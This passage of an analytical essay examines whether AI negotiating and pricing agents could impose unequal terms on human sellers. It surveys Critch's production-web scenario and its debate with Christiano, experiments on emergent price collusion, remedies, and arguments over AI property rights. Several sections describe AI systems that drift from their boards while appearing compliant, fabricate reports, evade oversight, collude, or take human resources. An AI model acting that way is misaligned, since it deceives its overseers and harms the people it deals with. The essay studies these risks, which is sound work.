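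After training, firms decide which agents to keep. Suppose 10% of purchasing agents run on settings that lead them to close 10% more deals than the rest, and in each round of replacement firms choose new agents of each kind in proportion to the deals that kind closed. After 30 rounds, about 66% of agents run on those settings.

Whether people suffer depends on why those agents close more deals. People benefit if the agents make fairer opening offers, but if the agents ignore sellers who take a day to reply, people selling without an agent lose sales. The makers may lose money too, since a slow seller who accepts 30 can be worth more than a fast one who insists on 50. Firms that count savings instead of deals would favour agents that succeed in pressing people for lower prices. But pressing people mostly serves the principal, so an agent that does it is closer to following an instruction than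 to acting on an incentive of its own.

### Reputation and money without an owner

An agent may get better offers if it has a good record with other agents. Suppose that claiming 70 instead of 50 gains an agent 20, while a complaint on its record loses it 100 in later deals. If other agents always file a complaint, claiming 70 from one of them leaves it 80 worse off. If only one in ten people files a complaint, it loses 10 on average by claiming 70 from a person, so it still comes out 10 ahead.

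Such a rating system would give agents an incentive to treat people worse, even if its designers never considered people. That incentive would disappear once more than a fifth of the people whom agents pressed filed complaints. A marketplace could reach that complaint rate by asking every human seller for a rating after each deal. Agents seem able to use such records, since most of the models in Chen's experiment rewarded individual outsiders for past generosity. Reputation can also hurt principals if an agent overpays other agents to protect its rating.

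An agent might also go on trading after its owner has died, gone bankrupt or forgotten about it. It keeps running only if it earns enough to pay for its computing, so the ownerless agents that remain are the profitable ones, even though they have no active owner to benefit. This process does not single out people for worse terms. An ownerless agent that never meets resistance from people would press them for better terms, but so would an agent with an owner.

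In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagined an economy full of such agents. A fictional company releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which software runs without managers. The DAOs arrange business deals by email, take a cut in digital currency and buy computing power to bargain better. One DAO builds free houses for much of humanity, and homeowners get free cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. The DAOs' factories later use up the farmland and water that people need.

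In this speculative story, people get excellent terms for a long time while they lose control of what the DAOs do with their earnings. A survey of prices could therefore find no convention against people in a market where λ was high.

### Critch's production web

The DAO story is one of four versions of what Critch calls the production web. Critch posted it on 31 March 2021 and argued about it at length in the comments with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

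In the first version, software firms sell "management assistants" that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind those that do, so they automate too. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities then trade with one another because they close deals faster. Eventually, they can operate together without anyone outside the group. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages.

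For a while, people get plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies that regulators can't follow, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts can't easily help, since the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually exhaust resources that people need and machines don't.

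Critch then changes who does what. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with loose rules grow until stricter ones relax theirs. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives it, whichever company or government takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and warns against treating the process itself as an agent.

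Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. An unequal convention is similarly hard to change, because a lone sawmill owner who holds out only loses her sale. Critch therefore thinks correcting AI systems one at a time won't be enough, and wants society to reduce competitive pressure as well.

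### Christiano's reply

Christiano asked why any company in the story would maximise production if its AI was aligned with the shareholders, meaning that it was trying to do what they wanted. He argued that an aligned company could automate fully, join the same trading network and be just as efficient, and would then hand the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board of what was coming. In his view, the story is dangerous "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned".

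Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. The control-loss formula for very long delegation chains repeatedly multiplies a number slightly below one by itself. After a million multiplications, even 0.9999 is practically zero.

He also explained how boards could give up control willingly. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without meeting first. The executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so.

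Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board really wants. So the dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch counted the executive as highly aligned because it followed the order to go faster, while Christiano counted it as misaligned because the board would have to supervise it constantly to get its money back.

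The rest of the dispute is about facts, and the most important of these is how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He imagined an economy where the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. By his estimate, that owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to saving gives an even smaller loss:

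10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup> ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69, a fall of about 31%.

But the result depends heavily on the gap in saving. An owner who had to spend half their income on people would keep only about 1% of their original share, though their wealth would still grow about a hundredfold. Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run. He worried about the early years, when companies that ignored human values could gain a small but growing lead and others would copy or invest in them.

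Christiano asked where that lead would come from. Critch's answer drew partly on the researcher Wei Dai's idea that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than mixed ones. Systems built to maximise production might then cooperate with each other more easily than the societies that built them do. Christiano objected that firms in the production web compete for profit. If American and Chinese makers of the same product gave each other their know-how, they would lose to firms that sold theirs. Critch replied that even two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. Neither had data, and they did not reach agreement on this point.

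Others questioned Critch about whether the boards would plausibly fail to agree. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people with aligned AI systems could have those systems work out how to cooperate. Carl Shulman argued that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders in time to force a slowdown. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance this century of human extinction through a race between cultures, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

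Christiano and Critch agreed that better bargaining and better alignment would both help. Christiano expected alignment of each AI with its own principal to prevent the production web, so he wanted more researchers working on that. Critch expected companies to work on it anyway, for commercial reasons, and wanted additional researchers to study how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements. Another commenter guessed that Christiano also thought checking what an AI is really doing becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable, while Critch thought the checks stay fairly easy but companies can't wait for them.

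Christiano left open that alignment could fail. A week after Critch's post, he published his own story of disaster, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected. In the story, developers train machines to produce results that people will approve of in hindsight. A factory fabricates its earnings reports, and security systems let invaders take a city as long as the cameras keep showing that all is well. Christiano stressed that every machine in the story is misaligned, so none is a helpful system thwarted by the others.

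Christiano's reply to Critch applies only to principals, and the sawmill owner isn't one. The furniture maker's agent can be perfectly aligned with the maker and still claim 70 from her. If Christiano is right, λ stays near zero and people as a whole lose little from an unequal convention, but she still loses 20 dollars a load. If Critch is right, the maker's shareholders may eventually lose their gains too, even if agents never treat people differently from machines.

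A class convention could still be a small case of the failure Critch describes. It requires only that principals fail to coordinate, not that their agents be misaligned.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Pricing experiments provide evidence that agents can settle into patterns their owners never requested. Suppose two sawmills use agents to set the price of identical timber. Each load costs 900 dollars to produce, and buyers will pay up to 1,000. They buy 100 loads a month, all from the cheaper mill, or half from each if the prices are equal. If the mills competed for only one month, each agent would do best to undercut the other until the price was close to 900, which economists call Bertrand competition.

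The calculation changes when the agents compete repeatedly. If both agents charge 1,000 dollars a load, each mill earns 5,000 dollars a month. An agent that drops its price to 999 sells all 100 loads and earns 9,900 that month. If the other agent then cuts its price to cost permanently, the first has gained 4,900 once and loses 5,000 in every later month. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, but we can't tell from the theory which price real agents will reach.

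*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether language-model agents reach high prices when nobody has instructed or intended them to collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues report that agents in such experiments can keep prices above the competitive level. The researchers then varied how sellers deploy the agents.

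| How the agents worked | Who competed | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price every period | Two agents of this kind | Could stay above the competitive level |
| Saw summaries of past results and set probabilities for different prices every 25 periods | Two agents of this kind | Moved towards the competitive level |
| One saw the full history; the other saw summaries without the rival's prices and updated every period | One agent of each kind | The first could set a high price, and the second learned to undercut it slightly |

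Bichler and colleagues say the agents in the second row had neutral prompts, which did not tell them to coordinate on high prices. In the mixed market, the agent that set the high price sometimes cut it briefly to win sales and then raised it again. Both sellers' prices can stay above cost in such a cycle. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators who examine only an agent's model and prompt could miss the cause of high prices, because the information the agent receives and how often it acts also matter.

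Pricing agents don't have to be language models to keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven standard learning algorithms, most of which ended up near the competitive price. But two copies of one called UCB, which favours options that might still turn out well, settled at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed. Buyers would pay these high prices even though it would be odd to say that UCB wanted them.

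Sellers also have a reason to adopt language-model agents. Simple algorithms that learn only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. Language-model agents adapted faster and earned more during that time. Their advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

Real markets also provide evidence, though it concerns pricing software in general. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), German petrol stations with a single local rival earned higher margins once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that faster pricing technology can raise every seller's prices even if only some sellers have it. Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it's unclear who would be liable if no human meant to collude.

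High prices harm buyers, but the extra money goes to the sellers who own the agents. λ is zero, and the conflict is between two groups of people, as the objection about principals holds. The evidence also partly supports that objection's opponents, because the pattern can arise from how agents respond to each other without any seller having chosen it. But the pattern isn't a class convention, because an agent that posts one price charges people and machines the same.

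Two findings in *Institutional AI* (2026) come closer to rules that give different parties different roles. In one experiment, language-model firms with lasting memory divided a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. In the other, by Affonso (2026), online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. This harmed the consumers who relied on those agents, and they might have done better shopping unaided.

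### How much of the gain leaks today

No statistic measures λ, so its current size is a matter of judgement. It is probably close to zero, because agents' earnings normally go into accounts that belong to people or firms. The gift that an agent bought itself in Project Deal was at most a trivial exception.

Leakage would not matter much unless ownerless agents became common. Even these agents pass some of their income on to people, because their payments for computing reach a data centre's staff and shareholders. Suppose half of their gains reach people this way.

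| Share of all agents' gains that goes to ownerless agents | Leakage (λ) | Average loss to people as a whole from a 70/30 convention, per load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 1 cent |
| 1% | 0.005 | 10 cents |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2 dollars |

Some of the leakage might be temporary. If an owner has only forgotten an agent, the money in its account may still belong to that owner, and an heir or a creditor could claim it later. The loss becomes permanent when an agent spends the money on electricity or materials for something no person wanted.

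## Whether competition, choice or correction would undo an unequal convention

An unequal convention would do limited harm if market forces soon ended it. The best-known reason to expect this comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which argued that people who act on a dislike of a group lose money by doing so. An employer who dislikes a group turns away workers who would do the job for less. A rival without the dislike hires them, has lower costs and gradually takes the first employer's customers.

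The argument also applies to an agent that is biased against people. Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent pays another agent 950 dollars for a load of timber when a sawmill owner would have sold the same timber for 940. Over 1,000 loads, the furniture maker wastes 10,000 dollars, and a competitor with an unbiased agent can sell chairs more cheaply. This can happen without anyone noticing the bias, but it requires an unbiased competitor. If every maker uses the same model, they all waste the same amount and the bias puts none of them at a disadvantage.

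A settled convention reverses the incentive in Becker's model, where an employer loses money by discriminating. People now claim 30 from agents, so an agent that claims 70 gets 70 and one that claims 50 gets 50. A maker that buys 1,000 loads a year from people therefore gives up 20,000 dollars a year by claiming an even split, and a competitor that still claims 70 can use the extra money to undercut it.

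### Competing for human sellers

A maker could still profit from offering fairer prices if they brought in more business. Suppose a maker announces that it pays unaided sellers more than the usual 930, and sellers switch to it. Each load still creates a gain of 100 to divide, and the maker can use all the timber it gets.

| Announced price | Maker's gain per load | Extra loads needed to match the profit at 930 |
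|---|---|---|
| 931 | 69 | 1.4% |
| 935 | 65 | 7.7% |
| 940 | 60 | 16.7% |
| 950 | 50 | 40% |

A maker who jumps to an even split needs 40% more timber, which few could attract or use, but one who raises its offer by a dollar needs hardly any more. If a competitor then offers 932 and the first maker answers with 933, the price can climb without anyone aiming at fairness. The demand game leaves out this bidding because players make their claims without seeing each other's, so nobody can advertise an offer.

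The announcement matters because looking for a better buyer takes time. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* showed that having ten possible buyers doesn't help a seller who expects the same bad offer from each. With a posted price, she knows where to go before she starts searching.

Two things could stop the price from climbing. If the sawmills produce more timber than the makers can use, no maker needs to attract sellers. And if competitors' agents match any new price within minutes, the first maker pays a dollar more on every load and gains no sellers. Agents that expect this may leave the price at 930, as the pricing agents in Bichler and colleagues' experiments could keep prices high without being told to. So competition helps people most where they have something scarce to sell and buyers are slow to copy each other.

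### Hiring an agent

The sawmill owner could also stop being an unaided person. The convention costs her 20% of whatever gain there is to divide. If an agent costs 2 dollars a deal and gets her an even split, hiring it pays when

0.2 × gain > 2 dollars, that is, when the gain is above 10 dollars.

She pays 2 dollars to recover 20 on a load of timber with a gain of 100 dollars. Someone selling a used lamp with a gain of 5 dollars would pay 2 dollars to recover only 1, so would do better to accept the bad split.

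The choice between a fee and a bad split is a version of the gate tax that Laurito and colleagues describe. The tax falls most heavily on small deals, taking 20% of any gain up to 10 dollars, either as a bad split or as a fee, but only 10% of a 20-dollar gain and 2% of a 100-dollar gain. A monthly subscription would shift the burden to people who rarely trade. At 20 dollars a month, it would save money only for someone whose deals produce more than 100 dollars of gains each month.

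The fee may not stay low either. The owner would pay up to 20 dollars a load for an agent, so a provider with no competitors could charge her 19. She would be only one dollar a load better off than before, and the provider would collect nearly everything the convention had cost her. Escaping the convention cheaply therefore depends on competition among the firms that sell agents. In the more speculative of Laurito and colleagues' two scenarios, the best models aren't for sale to ordinary people at any price.

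Buyers also have a reason to check who is behind a hired agent. If the owner's agent only relays her messages, the furniture maker loses 20 dollars a load by treating it as a machine. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues point to sumptuary laws, which in some societies stopped marginalised racial groups from dressing in ways that might make their racial identity unclear. A rule that agents deal on equal terms only with certified commercial agents could have a similar effect, even if its purpose were to prevent fraud.

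But an imperfect disguise may be enough. In another simulation by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues, tags were points on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents treated anyone with a close enough tag as a member of their own group. An agent's tag shifted slightly whenever it copied a more successful member of its group. Fair outcomes dominated when the two groups' tags drifted close together, and unfair ones appeared when the tags stayed apart. If people write more of their messages with a model's help, the difference in style that identifies them could fade in the same way, even if nobody hires a negotiator.

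An agent won't help a user who tells it to ask for too little. In some of the simulations, both groups ended up with the same tag, but the formerly disadvantaged group kept claiming the small share because none of its members still claimed half, so there was nobody to copy. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues regard this as largely an artifact, since a few random experiments would have ended it. A sawmill owner who has sold at 930 for years might still give her new agent 930 as her target, though a single higher request would show that 950 was available.

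People would remain exposed if they make only small or occasional deals, can't or won't use an agent, or have an agent that fails to pass as a machine. There might be few of them, but they would probably include many of the people with the least money.

### Refusing together

People who don't hire agents could refuse the small share together. Once more than 2/7 of them hold out for half, an agent earns less on average by claiming 70 than by claiming 50. But each agent knows only its own record, not how many people refuse overall. If it remembers its last 20 deals with people, it switches to 50 once at least 6 of those deals were refused. The next table shows how many agents would have met that many refusals by the time their memories had filled with new deals.

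| People who hold out for 50 | Agents that now claim 50 | Average gain of a person who holds out | Gain of a person who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 38% | 19 | 30 |
| 30% | 58% | 29 | 30 |
| 35% | 75% | 38 | 30 |
| 40% | 87% | 44 | 30 |

When fewer than 30% refuse, those who do fare much worse than their neighbours and have a strong reason to stop. Slightly above 30%, they do better, and others gain by joining them. A campaign that falls slightly short can therefore collapse, while a slightly larger one can spread by itself. It is uncertain how closely real agents would match these figures, since the tipping points in Ashery and colleagues' naming games varied widely.

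The agents' records also determine how much the holdouts lose before the convention changes. Suppose there are as many unaided people as agents, and they meet equally often. If everyone refuses, each agent meets its sixth refusal after six deals, and each person has lost 180 dollars, or 30 per refusal. Under the even split they then earn 20 dollars more per deal than under the old convention, so they recover the loss in nine deals. If only 40% refuse, six refusals take about 15 deals on average. Each holdout loses about 450 dollars and needs 23 further deals to recover it.

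Long memories make refusal far more expensive. An agent that weighs its last 1,000 deals equally changes its claim only after 286 refusals. Even if everyone refused, each person would lose 8,580 dollars before that happened, and a sawmill owner who sells 100 loads a year would have to keep refusing for almost three years. She could shorten that time by persuading buyers that the old records no longer predict anything, perhaps through a public pledge signed by many sellers. In real haggling, an agent might also improve its offer after the first refusal, which would reduce the loss.

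Popa-Wyatt and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which a disadvantaged group refuses to recognise the dominant group's tag and makes the same demands of everyone. They too note that its members would harm themselves for a time. Each member therefore has an incentive to let others do the refusing, because someone who gives way throughout the campaign keeps collecting 30 per deal and still gets 50 if the campaign succeeds.

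Three other obstacles are more practical:

- Competition law generally forbids rival sellers to agree on a price, so a pledge to refuse anything below 950 could itself be illegal unless an exemption covers it.
- Agents that keep records of individuals can pay known holdouts 950 and everyone else 930. The holdouts then get what they wanted, and the convention survives for the rest.
- People who hire agents leave the campaign. Suppose 30 of 100 sellers are willing to refuse. If 10 of those 30 buy agents instead, only 20 of the remaining 90 will hold out, or 22%, which is too few.

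Hiring an agent and refusing together therefore work against each other when the same determined people would do either.

### Correction by retraining

If a million purchasing agents run on one model, its developer can use a single update to change how all of them treat people. No human society has had that power over its customs. But first somebody has to find the unequal convention, and somebody who controls the model has to want to remove it.

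A careless search could fail if it counts what agents do but not whom they do it to, as Lee's experiment shows. When agents built on a Llama model could see the group names, the overall frequency of each action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But they complimented members of their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders.

Checking the agents' instructions for hostile language would not have worked either. Lee ran a second set of 360 simulations in which the prompt told agents that their groups were competing and that sticking together could benefit them. All six models showed bias with both this prompt and the neutral one. For four of them, the effect was stronger, relative to random variation, with the neutral prompt. Three models responded to the competitive prompt by complimenting almost everyone, which left little room to treat the groups differently. Deleting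 competitive language from a purchasing agent's prompt might therefore leave the bias in place or even increase it.

Lee recommends that auditors look at outcomes, such as whether the people behind different groups of agents end up with different resources. In the timber trade, an auditor would compare the prices human and machine sellers received. If prices have a standard deviation of 15 dollars, ten loads from each group are usually enough to detect a gap of 20 dollars, while a gap of 2 dollars takes about 1,000 from each. The auditor needs to know which sellers were human, so a marketplace that hides this from agents to protect people should still record it for auditors.

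A price gap alone wouldn't prove unequal treatment, since the human sellers' timber might be wetter or their replies slower. Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiments on a 2007 study by Carlsson and Rooth, who sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. An auditor could test purchasing agents similarly, using offers identical except for a label identifying whether the seller is a person. The auditor would also have to vary the agent's price record to find out whether the agent is biased or following a convention.

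Even after someone finds the pattern, the developer may have little motive to remove it. Its customers are the firms that save 20 dollars a load, while unaided people don't buy its negotiating agents. If it alone retrained its model, its agents would pay more for timber than its competitors' agents do. It might still retrain the model because of the law, bad publicity or its own principles. A rule that applied to all developers would make this easier, because no developer would lose business to another by having its agents pay people fairly.

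Whether a developer could end the convention alone depends on its market share. One whose model runs 70% of purchasing agents could, because that is above the 60% at which people do better to hold out for half, but one with 45% would need another developer to join it. The retrained agents would also need to ignore the old price files, since an agent that learns from them could start pressing people again. They should offer 950 outright, because people used to the old treatment would otherwise keep asking for 930.

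### Whether shared laws would protect people

If none of these remedies worked, people might still hope that AIs would have their own reasons to keep rules that protect everyone. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares a future with very capable robots to a country where one plans to retire. A retiree has few skills to offer, so it matters more that the locals respect property than that they share the retiree's values. He argues that human savings should be safe if robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves.

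In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that robots would hold back from attacking humans for the same reasons that societies don't eliminate their retirees. Short people could in principle kill all tall people, but they know that blond people might be next, and nobody could tell where the killing would end. An attack also takes coordination, and a well-integrated target group would hear about the plan early and propose a different victim.

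The fullest recent version is Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. He points out that the other 49 US states could change the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth of roughly a trillion dollars. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else's property would then look unsafe. As evidence that insecurity is ruinous, he cites Soviet Russia after 1918, where industrial output collapsed under mass confiscation, although world war and civil war had already damaged the economy.

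In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could follow a simple rule of cutting out those who produce nothing and sparing everyone who still does useful work. Assadi replies that today's useful AI will one day be obsolete and living off its savings, just as people are, so it would not want a rule under which the useless lose everything. The reply is weaker if upgrades can keep old AIs useful forever. Assadi asks why upgrades couldn't do the same for people, and Filan answers that software is easier to inspect and alter than a brain.

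The best recent statement of the critics' case is *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that AIs could respect each other's property and take ours "without any tension or contradiction". Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob his neighbours. Two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third that both trust, in arrangements that people could not join. If AIs can check directly who is trustworthy, they have less need to judge one another by how they treat humans.

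Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also asks why the division would be between AIs and humans rather than between coalitions that include both. He concedes that his argument fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else, or if people suddenly face a powerful and separate society of AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* traces the dispute to whether law is stable because of how institutions work in general or because of human traits such as empathy and conformism.

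Bargaining models support the critics on one point, that fairness within a class doesn't ensure fairness outside it. In Axtell and colleagues' simulation, a group could split evenly among its own members while taking 70 percent in bargains with the other group. But the models don't show that AIs would draw the line for property between themselves and humans. Lee's agents favoured their own group even when only a made-up name set it apart, which suggests that AIs could also divide among themselves, as Assadi expects.

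Economists have also asked when a dominant group gains from equal rules. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, model a society whose elite controls the means of violence and enjoys better treatment under law and custom. The elite may still do best under a law that binds everyone, because equal punishment makes its own members work harder, which encourages others to work harder too. In their model, equality is more likely when effort yields more and when the non-elite has more political power. The first condition could hold while agents still need people's timber, but it would do little to protect people whose work nobody needs.

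Even if Hanson and Assadi are right about property, their argument doesn't apply to the 70/30 split. It relies on seizures being hard to coordinate and on the fear that they will spread. An agent that presses the sawmill owner gains 20 by acting alone, and it breaks no property law when she accepts its price. Assadi's examples include empires such as the British Raj that conquered people without taking everything they had, so property systems can evidently survive a good deal of unequal treatment.

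His proposal would also change who gains from that treatment. If the agent owned and kept its earnings, λ would be 1, and the sawmill owner's 20 dollars would no longer go to the furniture maker or any other person. Assadi expects aligned AIs to give part of their wages to the companies that trained them, which would return some of the money to people, but not to the furniture maker.
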